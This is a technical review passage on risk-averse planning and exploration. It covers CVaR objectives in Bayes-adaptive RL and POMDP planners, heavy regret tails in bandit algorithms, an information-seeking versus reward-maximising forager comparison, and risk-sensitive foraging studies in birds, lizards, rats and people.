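An agent can earn less than it expected because the world is less favourable than it believed, or because events go badly in a world it understands perfectly. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) addresses both risks at once. The agent can see its current state but does not know the probabilities of its actions' outcomes. It starts with a prior belief over those probabilities and updates it from experience, so the probabilities are in effect the hidden state. The objective is the CVaR of the total reward.

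They proved that this is equivalent to maximising expected reward against an adversary. The adversary can raise the prior probability of unfavourable rules, and the probability of unfavourable events under any given rules, as long as the combined changes multiply the probability of any course of events by at most 1/α. The researchers solved this game approximately with a tree search in which the agent and the adversary take turns.

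The planner was tested in two settings. In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and has six chances to bet up to 10, without knowing the odds. In a driving task, a car crosses a network of four types of road, each with unknown travel times, and earns 80 minus the time taken. The figures are averages over 2,000 runs.

| | Maximises the mean | Maximises CVaR, worst 20% | Maximises CVaR, worst 3% |
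|---|---|---|---|
| Betting: mean | 59.4 | 46.8 | 10.0 |
| Betting: worst 20% | 17.1 | 20.1 | 10.0 |
| Betting: worst 3% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Driving: mean | 50.2 | 38.3 | 29.6 |
| Driving: worst 20% | 21.5 | 27.8 | 25.4 |
| Driving: worst 3% | 5.6 | 18.9 | 23.5 |

In the driving task, the planner improved the worst runs as intended, more than quadrupling the average of the worst 3%, but it reduced mean reward by 41%. In the betting game, optimising for the worst 20% of runs lowered mean reward by 12.6 units and raised the tail average by about 3. Even that gain is uncertain, because each tail figure has a standard error of about 1.

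The agent that optimised for the worst 3% of betting runs finished with the 10 units it started with, so it apparently almost never bet. Under the prior, the agent expects a 1 in 11 chance of losing its first bet. At α = 0.03, the adversary can multiply probabilities by up to 33, which is enough to make that loss certain, so the agent avoids betting. At α = 0.2, the limit is 5, which raises the chance of losing only to 45%, and the bet is still worth taking.

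### Heavy tails in bandit problems

The clearest proofs of what an agent must give up for a light tail come from bandit problems. The agent chooses repeatedly among several options, or arms, each with a random reward whose average is unknown. This is a POMDP in which the hidden state, the set of reward distributions, never changes. The agent can learn about an arm only by choosing it and accepting whatever reward it gives.

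Researchers score bandit algorithms by regret, the average reward lost by not always choosing the best arm. If Nᵢ is the number of times the agent chose arm i in T rounds, and Δᵢ is the gap between that arm's average payoff and the best one, then

R(T) = Σᵢ Nᵢ Δᵢ

This literature also uses "consistent" in a technical sense. An algorithm is consistent if its expected regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T in every environment of a given class. This definition concerns mean regret, not how steady the results are.

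The lowest expected regret that a consistent algorithm can achieve grows in proportion to log T. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, showed that when algorithms are tuned to reach this minimum, the distribution of their regret has a very heavy tail. For many kinds of reward, including normally distributed ones, the probability that regret exceeds a large x falls only as fast as 1/x, for x up to a limit proportional to T.

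The usual cause of a disaster is bad luck at the start. Suppose the best arm pays μ₁ on average and the next best μ₂, but the first few payments from the best arm average only z, which is below μ₂. Let d(z, μ) measure how quickly data that look like z would rule out a true average of μ. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An algorithm tuned for the lowest expected regret returns to an arm that looks this bad only about log T ÷ d(z, μ₂) times in the whole run.
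2. The probability that the best arm goes on looking this bad for n plays is about e^(−n d(z, μ₁)).
3. Putting the first number in place of n gives a probability of about T^(−d(z, μ₁) ÷ d(z, μ₂)) that the algorithm never discovers its mistake.

For normal rewards, d is proportional to the squared distance between its two arguments. If μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0, the exponent is −4 when z is −1 and −1.23 when z is −9, and it approaches −1 as z falls further. The chance of losing reward for almost the entire run is therefore about 1/T on a logarithmic scale.

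In most runs, regret stays near its average, with fluctuations that grow only as the square root of log T. But rare runs with very high regret dominate the variance. Fan and Glynn proved that the average of squared regret grows roughly at least as fast as T, so the standard deviation grows at least about as fast as √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, √T is 1,000, while the natural logarithm of T is only about 14.

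More exploration makes very large regrets less likely. Fan and Glynn modified an algorithm that always plays the arm with the highest plausible average, widening its range of plausible values so that it explores 1 + b times as much. The probability of a regret above x then falls at least as fast as 1/x^(1+b), and expected regret is 1 + b times as large. With b = 1, expected regret doubles, but the probability of a regret above 10,000 drops from roughly one in 10,000 to one in 100 million, again ignoring constants.

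The regret tail is not always as heavy as 1/x. For arms with rewards of 0 or 1, where the best arm yields 1 with probability 0.8 and the next best with probability 0.68, Fan and Glynn's formula gives a tail exponent of −1.41 without any extra exploration. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much broader classes of reward. It shows that the condition behind the 1/x tail fails for the class of all distributions with bounded rewards, and derives an exact tail rate for rewards that take finitely many values.

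A tail that falls as a power of x is still heavy, but no consistent algorithm can do much better. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk*, proved that for any such algorithm the probability of regret proportional to T cannot fall as fast as e^(−T^c) for any positive c. An algorithm can have an exponentially small tail if it only has to meet a looser standard, in which expected regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, in the hardest environment for each T. Their algorithm meets that standard, and its probability of regret proportional to T falls as e^(−c√T) for some constant c. It explores more early in the run and exploits more near the end than standard methods do.

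*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) maps the whole trade-off between expected regret and the probability of a much larger regret. If expected regret in a fixed environment is allowed to grow as T^β over a run of T steps, the lowest achievable probability is about e^(−T^β), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. For T = 10,000, raising β from ¼ to ½ raises the scale of expected regret from 10 to 100 and lowers the probability from e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, to e^(−100). If the agent does not know T in advance, the lowest achievable probability for a regret of x is about e^(−x^β), which is higher whenever x is smaller than T.

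These theorems support part of the case for information-seeking, since continuing to sample arms that look poor makes a heavy regret tail lighter. But the amount of sampling is set by a target for the tail, not by maximising information gain. Regret, as defined here, also excludes random variation in individual rewards, so an algorithm with a light regret tail may still settle on an arm whose rewards are high on average but vary widely. To avoid such an arm, the designer would need a criterion like the three above.

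### When risk aversion means looking less

In the Tiger table, more aversion to risk led to more listening because the agent must eventually open a door, and listening makes that gamble safer. If the agent could instead walk away at any time for zero reward, a reward-maximiser would still listen, since a lead of three earns 5.2 on average. But the CVaR of the worst 5% is negative for every rule in the table, so an agent maximising that CVaR would leave without listening if it had to choose between those rules and leaving at once. The agent with exponential utility would stay, because its certainty equivalent at a lead of four is 3.8.

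Bäuerle and Rieder prove a general result of this kind for stopping problems. A seller receives offers for a house, one at a time, and learns about the market from each. Rejecting an offer means paying to keep the house and hoping for a better one. They show that a more risk-averse seller never stops later than a less risk-averse one, and so never collects more information. (Their introduction states the reverse, but the theorem and its proof are clear.)

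Suppose the seller has an offer of 100, and waiting costs 2 and brings a last offer of either 90 or 120 with equal probability. Waiting is worth 103 on average, so a reward-maximiser waits. With an exponential utility and θ = 0.04, waiting has a certainty equivalent of only 98.7, so the seller accepts the 100. The proof relies on the agent knowing exactly what it will get by stopping. In Tiger the agent does not know this, so the theorem does not apply and the effect can be reversed.

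A risk-averse agent therefore tends to gather more information when acting is risky and observing is safe, but it may gather less when it can safely opt out or can learn only by taking the risk. In a bandit problem, for example, an agent that avoids an unfamiliar arm because its rewards might be low will never find out if they are high.

### Which uncertainty the planner guards against

Recent planners for POMDPs differ in where they apply the CVaR, and this also affects how they treat information. Rigter and colleagues applied it to the total reward of a run, which is closest to what people mean by avoiding bad runs but is hard to compute. In *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) used a substitute that is easier to compute. At every step, it adds the expected immediate cost to the CVaR of the future value, taken over the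 beliefs that may come next. They adapted three existing planners to use it and report lower tail risk on benchmark problems than with the risk-neutral originals. That comparison does not show how the adapted planners would perform against one that seeks information.

Iterating the CVaR makes the planner very pessimistic over long horizons. If steps are independent, the probability that five in a row each fall in the worst 5% is about one in 3 million. Iterating also makes values hard to estimate, since the bound on the error grows as (1/α) to the power of the number of steps left. In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) instead take the CVaR of the immediate cost over the states the agent might be in now, and then average over the future as usual. Any standard planner can use this new cost unchanged, and the factor 1/α enters the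 error bounds once instead of compounding.

A small example shows how this affects the demand for information. An agent must take an action that costs 10 if a hidden fault is present and nothing otherwise. The fault has a 10% probability. The agent can first look, at no cost, and learn whether the fault is there, but it has no other action to switch to, so looking doesn't change the cost it will incur. With α = 0.2 and no discounting, the two plans score as follows under each criterion, in units of cost.

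| | Do not look | Look |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR of the cost actually paid | 5 | 5 |
| Iterated CVaR | 1 | 5 |
| CVaR of the immediate cost | 5 | 1 |

A planner that uses iterated CVaR would give up to 4 to avoid looking, because looking might lead to a belief in which the future is bad. A planner that uses the CVaR of the immediate cost would give up to 4 to look, because it treats present uncertainty as a cost in itself.

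The second planner behaves here much like one that minimises entropy. Its cost, like entropy, cannot rise on average when the agent makes an observation, although it ignores differences between states with the same cost. But neither planner would make the agent's actual costs steadier by incurring a cost to look or to avoid looking. Only the CVaR of the cost actually incurred gives a free look its correct value in this case, which is zero.

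## A direct comparison in a changing two-choice task

An information-seeking agent's rewards may vary less than a reward-maximiser's, even though its objective includes no variance penalty or CVaR. Barendregt and colleagues tested this in a foraging task where the better of two patches keeps changing. Their reward-maximising agent, rewardmax, and their information-seeking agent, infomax, both have an accurate model of the environment, update their beliefs by the same rule and plan over the same number of steps, so only their objectives differ. The preprint appeared in March 2025 and the journal version in April 2026, in the Journal of the Royal Society Interface (volume 23, issue 237).

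### The task

The forager has ten time steps. On each one it either samples, which means taking another look at the patches, or commits, which means choosing a patch and collecting whatever it gives. Three probabilities describe the environment:

- h is the accuracy of a sample. In the main comparison it is 0.75.
- q is the reliability of the feedback from a commitment. The better patch gives 100 with probability q and −100 otherwise. The worse patch gives −100 with probability q and 100 otherwise.
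- ε is the probability that the better patch becomes the worse one after a commitment. At ε = 0 nothing ever changes, and at ε = 0.5 each new trial is a fresh coin toss.

A trial lasts from one commitment to the next, and the state doesn't change during a trial, however many samples the forager takes. The researchers simulated 10,000 runs for each combination of q and ε.

The outcome of a commitment is evidence as well as reward. Let p be the probability that the left patch is better, and suppose the forager chooses left. If it receives the reward, Bayes' rule changes p to

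qp ÷ [qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)]

and after a punishment the same formula applies with q and 1 − q exchanged. The patches may then swap, which changes any probability p to (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

For example, if q = 0.8, ε = 0.1 and a forager is 75% sure of the left patch, a reward raises its belief to 0.923, and allowing for a possible swap lowers that to 0.838. A punishment lowers its belief to 0.429, and allowing for a possible swap raises that to 0.443. So one punishment is enough to make the forager slightly prefer the right patch.

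### What rewardmax maximises

A correct choice earns 100q − 100(1 − q) = 100(2q − 1) on average, and an incorrect choice loses the same amount. Committing to the likelier patch therefore has an expected immediate reward of 100(2q − 1)|2p − 1|. With k steps left, the utilities of the two actions are

- commit: 100(2q − 1)|2p − 1| + γ E[Uₖ₋₁(p′)]
- sample: γ E[Uₖ₋₁(p′)]

Here p′ is the next belief, E averages over what the forager might observe, and Uₖ₋₁ is the larger of the two utilities with one fewer step. The forager always commits on the last step, because a sample would come too late to use.

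Suppose two steps are left, q is 0.8, ε is 0.1 and there is no discounting. From 50/50, sampling and then committing earns 60 × 0.5 = 30. Committing immediately earns nothing on average, but the feedback leaves the forager 74% sure of one patch, so the second commitment earns 60 × 0.48 = 28.8. Rewardmax therefore samples, by a margin of 1.2. From 75/25, committing twice earns 30 + 28.8 = 58.8 and sampling first earns 30, so Rewardmax commits immediately.

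### Why infomax commits at all

Infomax uses the same measure of uncertainty as infotaxis but adds up information gain over the whole run. With γ set to 0, it reduces to the infotaxis objective. Its utilities are

- sample: H(p) − E[H(p′)] + γ E[Uₖ₋₁(p′)]
- commit: H(p̄) − E[H(p′)] + γ E[Uₖ₋₁(p′)]

where p̄ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) is the belief the forager would have after a possible swap if it received no feedback. The first two terms in the commitment formula measure only what the feedback adds. The old state helps to predict the new one even when the feedback is useless, and Barendregt and colleagues chose this baseline so that infomax gets no credit for that.

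The baseline also means that infomax is not penalised for the uncertainty that a possible swap adds. With q = 0.8 and ε = 0.1 again, a forager that is 90% sure of a patch has an entropy of 0.469 bits. If it commits, the possible swap alone would raise the entropy to 0.680 bits, and the feedback lowers it to 0.637 on average. The commitment therefore scores 0.680 − 0.637 = 0.043 bits, even though the forager ends up less certain on average than it was before.

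Another sample would score more, 0.070 bits, so a forager that planned only one step ahead would sample. But with two informative steps left, two samples yield 0.132 bits in total, while a commitment followed by a sample yields 0.149. The commitment starts a new trial with new uncertainty, so the next sample yields more information there. Infomax therefore commits both for the information in the feedback and for the more informative sample that follows.

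The goal of gaining information does not determine which patch infomax chooses. A reward from the left patch and a punishment from the right patch are equally strong evidence that the left is better, so either choice brings the same information. The belief update that Barendregt and colleagues use after feedback applies to a forager that picks the patch more likely to be better, which adds a preference about reward that the information objective lacks. If infomax chose patches at random, its mean reward would be zero however much it knew.

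The objective also does not rank the actions on the last step, because further information has no value then and every action scores zero. Whether infomax commits on that step depends on how the programmer breaks the tie, and with only ten steps this can noticeably affect its mean reward.

### When feedback makes sampling unnecessary

If the environment is stable and feedback is reliable, both foragers stop sampling and instead commit on every step. Comparing them at the start of the run, when the belief is 50/50, shows where this behaviour begins.

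A sample raises the forager's confidence in one patch to h, which is 75% here. A blind commitment raises it to q, but the possible swap then reduces it to A = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q). Neither action earns any reward on average at this point, so Rewardmax prefers the one that leaves it more confident, because it can then choose better later. Infomax prefers the same action, because it gains 1 − H(h) bits from the sample and 1 − H(A) bits from the commitment. Both should commit when A is greater than h.

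Barendregt and colleagues reach the same condition by comparing how far each action moves the log of the odds. They write the boundary as

(1 − h)[(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)] = h[εq + (1 − ε)(1 − q)]

The bracket on the right equals 1 − A, so the equation says (1 − h)A = h(1 − A). The term hA appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

(1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = h

At h = 0.75 and ε = 0.1, this gives 0.8q + 0.1 = 0.75, so the boundary is at q ≈ 0.81. With no change between trials (ε = 0), the boundary is at q = 0.75, where feedback is as accurate as a sample. It rises to about 0.92 at ε = 0.2, and above ε = 0.25 even perfect feedback does not reach it.

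The formula is only approximate for a whole run because it covers only the first action, but it explains how the commit-only region moves when Barendregt and colleagues change the other parameters. More accurate samples shrink the region. At h = 0.95, for instance, it disappears for any ε above 0.05. Making a commitment take two steps also shrinks the region, while making a sample take two steps enlarges it. Changing the budget to 5 or 25 steps barely moves it.

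Changing the payoffs changes only rewardmax's behaviour. If a reward is worth 110 and a punishment still −100, committing blindly earns 5 on average instead of 0, so rewardmax commits more readily. Infomax behaves exactly as before, and would even if a punishment were ten times worse. Any steadiness in its results therefore doesn't come from taking into account how much a mistake would lose.

### Bursts and disagreements

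Barendregt and colleagues described behaviour away from the boundary by counting consecutive actions of the same kind, which they call bursts. In one example run of rewardmax, the commitments came in bursts of 2, 1, 2 and 1, with four single samples between or around them. The average sample burst was 1 and the average commit burst was 1.5, so the ratio of sample to commit bursts was 2/3. A ratio above 1 indicates that the forager leans towards exploring, and a ratio below 1 indicates that it leans towards exploiting what it knows.

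Both foragers explored more as the environment became more volatile or the feedback less reliable, and both stopped sampling in roughly the region the formula predicts. The change was sharper for rewardmax than for infomax. Rewardmax had a ratio of exactly 1 over part of the map, as it would if it took one sample before each commitment.

The researchers then gave both foragers the same sequence of beliefs and counted how often the two chose the same action, which they call action alignment. Alignment was highest where both foragers committed on every step, and lowest where feedback was reliable and ε was intermediate.

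The reason can be seen in a case with perfect feedback, where every commitment reveals which patch was better, so the next trial begins with a belief of 1 − ε in that patch. Committing again at once earns 100(1 − 2ε) on average. For ε of 0.25 or more, taking one sample first earns 50 over two steps, or 25 per step. In a long run, rewardmax should therefore commit at every step if ε is below 0.375, and alternate between sampling and committing if ε is higher. Below 0.375, it samples only once, at the start, when it has no feedback to use.

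Infomax starts sampling regularly at a much lower ε, about 0.27, because samples then provide more information per step than feedback does. Between 0.27 and 0.375, the two foragers have the same beliefs but usually act differently. At ε = 0.3, for example, each begins a trial 70% sure of a patch. Rewardmax commits, while infomax takes a sample first and commits if it supports that belief.

### Mean reward and consistency

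Barendregt and colleagues report that rewardmax earned more on average, by about 25–33% of a correct response, and that the gap was largest at intermediate to high reliability and stability. Average earnings were nearly identical when feedback was unreliable or when both foragers only committed. Infomax had the higher robustness ratio κ across a broad range of settings.

The table shows how both findings can hold. It gives approximate long-run values for perfect feedback, calculated from the two sets of utilities without discounting. These values leave out the start and end of a run. The standard deviations and κ are for runs of 100 steps.

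| | Rewardmax, ε = 0.3 | Infomax, ε = 0.3 | Rewardmax, ε = 0.5 | Infomax, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments per 100 steps | 100 | 37 | 50 | 24 |
| Share of commitments correct | 70% | 85% | 75% | 90% |
| Mean reward per step | 40 | 26 | 25 | 19 |
| Standard deviation of the rate | 9.2 | 4.7 | 6.1 | 3.4 |
| κ | 4.4 | 5.5 | 4.1 | 5.5 |

At ε = 0.3, infomax earns 35% less reward than rewardmax, but the standard deviation of its reward is 49% lower. At ε = 0.5, the reductions are 24% and 44%. Infomax commits less often and is right more often when it does, both of which reduce the spread. It waits because a second sample would still provide information, even when that sample would not raise expected reward enough to justify the time.

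In a ten-step run at ε = 0.5, rewardmax earns 25 per step with a κ of 1.29. Infomax earns 18.9 per step with a κ of 1.55 if it commits to its best guess on the last step, and 13.0 with a κ of 1.46 if it doesn't. Infomax is more consistent by this measure in both cases, but its mean reward is lower by about 6% of the reward for a correct response in the first case and 12% in the second.

### How large "slightly more" is

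Barendregt and colleagues call the reward advantage slight in their preprint's abstract, which is hard to reconcile with a gap of 25–33% of a correct response. In the journal version's abstract, they kept "slightly more reward" but stopped calling the differences in behaviour "subtle".

The gap of 25 to 33% is the difference in reward rates divided by the 100 units that a correct response earns. A rate is reward per time step, so the gap amounts to 250 to 330 units over ten steps, or about three extra correct choices. If the percentage referred to a whole run, the gap would be slight, at 25 to 33 units out of a total that can reach several hundred. The table supports the per-step reading, because at ε = 0.3 the gap of 14 units per step would come to 140 over ten steps.

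A gap of that size is large compared with what the foragers earn. With perfect feedback, infomax gives up the most reward just after it starts sampling regularly, at an ε of about 0.27. Rewardmax earns about 46 per step there in a long run, so a loss of 25 would be more than half. In the long-run calculation, the loss is about 19, or 42%. It can be larger with a ten-step limit, particularly if infomax does not commit at the end.

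"Slightly" is accurate for the parts of the map where the two means nearly coincide. The 25–33% figure cannot hold there, so it must describe the settings where the foragers differ most. Where infomax behaves differently enough to be much more consistent, it can also earn substantially less.

### Discounting and the reversal

The ranking by mean reward changes when the foragers discount future rewards. Barendregt and colleagues repeated the comparison at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0, still scoring both foragers on their undiscounted reward rate. As γ fell, infomax increasingly earned more than rewardmax in volatile or unreliable environments. Its advantage in κ also grew, and the two foragers chose the same action less often.

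Discounting makes sampling less valuable to rewardmax. Suppose feedback is perfect and ε is 0.4, so each trial begins with a 60% belief. Committing on every step earns 20 per step, and alternating samples with commitments earns 25. With discount factor γ, committing on every step is worth 20 ÷ (1 − γ) and alternating is worth 50γ ÷ (1 − γ²), which is larger only if γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.5, rewardmax therefore commits on every step and earns a fifth less than it would by alternating. Its κ falls by half because it makes twice as many commitments and only 60% of them are right.

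At γ = 0, rewardmax never samples. When feedback barely helps predict the next trial, rewardmax's commitments are close to guesses. Each has an expected reward near zero but can still gain or lose 100, so the mean reward is low and the spread is wide.

Barendregt and colleagues' explanation for the reversal, that infomax can still balance samples against feedback when it no longer looks ahead, cannot be complete. At ε = 0.5, feedback gives no information about the next trial, so commitments score zero and an infomax forager with γ = 0 samples on each of the first nine steps. If it commits on the tenth, it is right 95% of the time when feedback is perfect and earns about 90, or 9 per step. The rewardmax forager with γ = 0 guesses on all ten steps and earns nothing on average.

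Infomax wins that comparison, but rewardmax would earn 25 per step in the same environment without discounting. The reversal happens because a rewardmax forager with a low γ maximises something other than its score. Discounting also hurts infomax, which then gives less weight to the new uncertainty that a commitment would bring and so commits less. Information is a better guide than immediate reward for an agent that cannot plan ahead, but this is not a reason to avoid planning ahead when it is possible.

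### Limits of the comparison

The results concern run-to-run spread. Barendregt and colleagues calculate κ separately for each combination of q and ε and find that infomax has the higher κ in many of them. They describe its reliability as consistent across changes to the environment, but this does not mean that its mean reward varies less from one environment to another.

With perfect feedback, infomax's reward can vary more. In a long run at ε = 0.26, both foragers commit on every step and earn 48 per step. At ε = 0.27, rewardmax earns 46, but infomax switches to regular sampling and earns about 27, because committing and sampling bring nearly equal information there but very different rewards. The ten-step limit would make this drop smaller. A small change in the environment can still change infomax's reward greatly while barely affecting its objective.

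The task also has only two patches, so evidence against one is always evidence for the other. Barendregt and colleagues expect infomax to do even better with three or more, where ruling out one patch leaves several possibilities open. They suggest that trying patches in turn could then be informative even when the choices are wrong. This might also lose reward, and they did not test either possibility.

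The state also cannot change while the forager is still sampling. Within a trial, old samples are therefore as informative as new ones, and continuing to sample is safer than it would be if the patches could swap at any moment. Barendregt and colleagues expect that changes within a trial would make the two foragers behave more differently, but they don't predict which would benefit.

The researchers also did not include an agent that optimises consistency directly. In a long run at ε = 0.5 with perfect feedback, infomax samples until one patch leads by two observations and then commits. Waiting for a lead of three lowers the mean from 19 to 14 per step but raises κ by a further 7%. Infomax is more consistent than rewardmax by this measure, but it is not the most consistent policy available, even in the researchers' task.

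## When a consistent outcome is worth having

Infomax's higher κ helps a forager only if κ measures something the forager needs. A version of the task small enough to solve exactly shows when it does.

### Three ways to use ten steps

The ten steps, the 75% accuracy of a sample and the payoffs of 100 and −100 are the same as in the infomax comparison. Feedback is perfect, and the better patch changes at random after every choice, so nothing learned in one trial helps in the next. The forager could follow any of these fixed policies:

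- Policy A samples once and chooses the patch that the sample favours.
- Policy B samples until one patch leads by two and then chooses it, as infomax does here in a long run.
- Policy C samples nine times and makes a single choice, following the majority.

Under policy A, each choice earns 50 on average, with a variance of 100² − 50² = 7,500. Five choices earn 250 on average, with a standard deviation of √37,500, or about 194.

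Under Policy B, the forager's two samples agree 62.5% of the time, and otherwise it starts again. When the samples agree, they are right 90% of the time, so each choice earns 80 on average, with a variance of 3,600. In ten steps, the forager makes no choice in 2.0% of runs, one in 13.2%, two in 60.4% and three in 24.4%. It averages 2.07 choices, for a mean reward of 166. Mistakes contribute 2.07 × 3,600 = 7,462 to the variance of the total reward, and the varying number of choices adds 80² × 0.450 = 2,879, so the standard deviation is 102.

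| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of choices | 5 | 2.07 | 1 |
| Share of choices correct | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Mean total reward | 250 | 166 | 90 |
| Standard deviation | 194 | 102 | 43 |
| κ | 1.29 | 1.63 | 2.09 |
| Chance of a net loss | 10.4% | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| Chance of earning nothing or less | 10.4% | 15.5% | 4.9% |

Policy A earns about 50% more than policy B, but B is more consistent by κ and makes a net loss less often. However, B also finishes on exactly zero in 12.9% of runs, usually after one right choice and one wrong one, so a forager that needed any gain at all would do better with A. Policy C has the highest κ of the three, but it loses reward nearly twice as often as B and earns just over a third as much as A.

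### What raises κ

For a fixed number n of independent choices, each right with probability a,

κ = √n × (2a − 1) ÷ (2√(a(1 − a)))

Making fewer choices lowers κ, and making more accurate ones raises it. If a forager using policy A stopped after two choices, its standard deviation would fall from 194 to 122, but its mean would fall to 100 and its κ to 0.82. Two choices at 90% accuracy would give a κ of 1.89. Policy B has a lower κ than that because its number of choices varies. Its advantage over A in κ therefore comes entirely from the accuracy of each choice, which more than makes up for making fewer choices.

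Ranking by standard deviation alone would place stopping after two choices above making all five, and never choosing above everything else, because a forager that never chooses always earns zero. κ avoids this by putting the mean in the numerator.

Even so, κ can be higher for a policy that is plainly worse. Suppose one policy earns 90 or 110 and another earns 110 or 210, each with equal probability. The second never earns less than the first, but its κ is 3.2, compared with 10 for the first. Like a variance penalty, κ counts unusually good results against a policy.

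### A cost that reverses the ranking

κ also depends on where the designer puts zero. Suppose every step uses up c units of energy, whatever the forager does. The cost is unavoidable, so it gives none of the three policies a reason to change, and it leaves their standard deviations as they were. It lowers each mean by 10c, which matters most to the policies that earn least:

- Policy A: κ = (250 − 10c) ÷ 194
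- Policy B: κ = (166 − 10c) ÷ 102

The two are equal when c is about 7.3. At a cost of 8 per step, κ is 0.88 for A, 0.84 for B and 0.24 for C, which reverses the original order. Which behaviour is more consistent in a given environment therefore depends on whether the forager's upkeep is subtracted from its reward. Barendregt and colleagues include no such cost when they calculate κ, although a real animal burns energy while it searches.

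### Needing a minimum

Many agents need a certain amount of reward and gain little from more. This table gives the probability that each policy earns at least a required total in ten steps.

| Required total | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 97.4% | 95.1% |
| 100 | 89.6% | 84.5% | 95.1% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 300 | 63.3% | 17.8% | 0% |
| 400 | 23.7% | 0% | 0% |

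To reach 300, a forager using policy A must get at least four of its five choices right, which happens 63% of the time. With policy B, it must fit in three choices and get them all right, which has a probability of 0.244 × 0.729, or 18%. Each policy is the best of the three for some requirement, so no single measure of spread could rank them for every forager. Conditional value at risk could not do so either, because it averages the worst runs regardless of how many miss the requirement.

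Behavioural ecologists have studied this problem since about 1980 under the name of risk-sensitive foraging, where "risk" means variability in the food obtained. In 1981 David Stephens modelled a small bird in winter that must store enough energy by dusk to survive the night. Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the derivation. If the bird's reserves at dusk are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it needs R to survive, then

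probability of survival = 1 − Φ(z), where z = (R − μ) ÷ σ

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The bird should make z as small as possible. If two food sources have the same mean and that mean is above R, the bird should take the steadier one, because variation can only drag it below the line. If the mean is below R, the steady source means certain death and the bird should gamble. This is the energy-budget rule.

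In this formula, z equals −κ when R is zero. If rewards are normally distributed, ranking policies by κ is therefore the same as ranking them by their chance of finishing above zero. Deducting 7.3 from the reward at each step is equivalent to requiring a total of 73 over ten steps. For requirements above 73, the model ranks policy A above B, and the exact figures agree except at 200, a total that A cannot earn exactly.

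The energy-budget rule compares options with equal means, so it does not determine whether A or B is better. With a requirement of 100, for example, both policies earn more than enough on average. A bird that therefore chose the steadier policy, B, would survive less often than one that chose A, because A's higher mean outweighs its wider spread.

### How much the spread matters

The value of a consistent food source depends on how close the bird is to its requirement. Lim and colleagues measure this value as the difference in survival between a constant source and a variable one with the same mean. Suppose the requirement is 1 and the variable source has a standard deviation of 0.33. If the mean is 1.1, choosing the variable source lowers the chance of survival from 100% to 62%. At a mean of 1.5 it lowers it to 93.5%, and at 2.3 the loss is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so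 a bird with ample reserves gains almost nothing from consistency.

Stephens's bird uses one food source all day. Houston and Rosenström (2023) explain in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* that the rule still holds if the bird can switch, with the bird comparing its requirement with the reserves it currently expects to have at dusk. A forager that needs 300 and gets its first three choices right under policy A should stop choosing. This change alone raises its chance of success from 63.3% to 65.9%.

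A second requirement can make variation worthwhile again. Lim and colleagues consider an animal that needs 1 unit to survive and 3 to breed, with each worth half of its total score. On average it will have 2.9 units. A constant source guarantees survival but rules out breeding, for a score of 0.50. A source with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 gives a 97% chance of surviving and a 46% chance of breeding, for a score of about 0.72, so this well-fed animal should choose the variable source. Houston and Rosenström note that such a model can also favour an intermediate amount of variation, a preference experimenters found in rufous hummingbirds.

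Consistency is worth having when each extra unit of reward brings less benefit than the one before. An agent benefits from variation instead when each extra unit brings more benefit than the last, as happens just below a threshold. If benefit rises in direct proportion to reward, the agent should maximise the mean and ignore the spread.

### Whether animals follow the rule

The idea came from an experiment that Caraco, Martindale and Whittam published in 1980. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (De Agrò, Grimwade and colleagues, 2021) describes how yellow-eyed juncos chose between a feeder that always held the same number of seeds and one that held the same number on average but varied. Birds with plenty of energy preferred the constant feeder, and birds short of energy preferred the variable one.

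Later experiments have mostly failed to repeat the switch. Houston and Rosenström cite a 2013 review by Kacelnik and El Mouden, in which only 10 of 35 studies found that changing an animal's energy budget changed its preference as predicted. Lim and colleagues reply that many of the negative results came from larger animals, which can survive a bad day, or from conditions where the choice would barely have affected survival. This explanation is a fair reading of the mathematics, but it makes the rule hard to refute. An animal far from its requirement could show any preference without contradicting the rule, so an experiment tests the rule only if the researchers know how close the animals are to starvation.

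Houston and Rosenström raise an objection that this reply does not answer. Under the rule, a bird that was already short of food would never switch to the constant source after a poor result from the variable one, because that result leaves it even further behind. Yet monkeys and people often repeat a gamble after a win and abandon it after a loss.

Recent studies give the rule partial support. In *Risk-sensitive foraging in a tropical lizard*, Banerjee and Thaker (2025) let 46 lizards choose between a dish with two mealworms and a dish with either none or four. Lizards that fed every day chose the constant dish an average of 9.9 times and the variable dish 7.3 times. Those that went without food for 48 hours between test days chose the constant dish an average of 7.5 times and the variable dish 10 times. The preference reversed as predicted, but it was mild in both groups. Banerjee and Thaker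 did not measure the lizards' energy budgets, and the two groups' average changes in body mass were similar, so the hungry lizards may not have been close to starvation.

In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025), rats spent less time in variable patches than in standard ones when travel between patches was short. When longer travel made food scarcer, they became indifferent to the variation and spent equal time in both.

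In studies of people, experimenters can set the requirement. *Foraging in a non-foraging task* (Mochizuki, Harasawa and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which participants made eight risky choices and kept their winnings only if they reached a target. Participants took more risk when they needed more per remaining choice to reach it.

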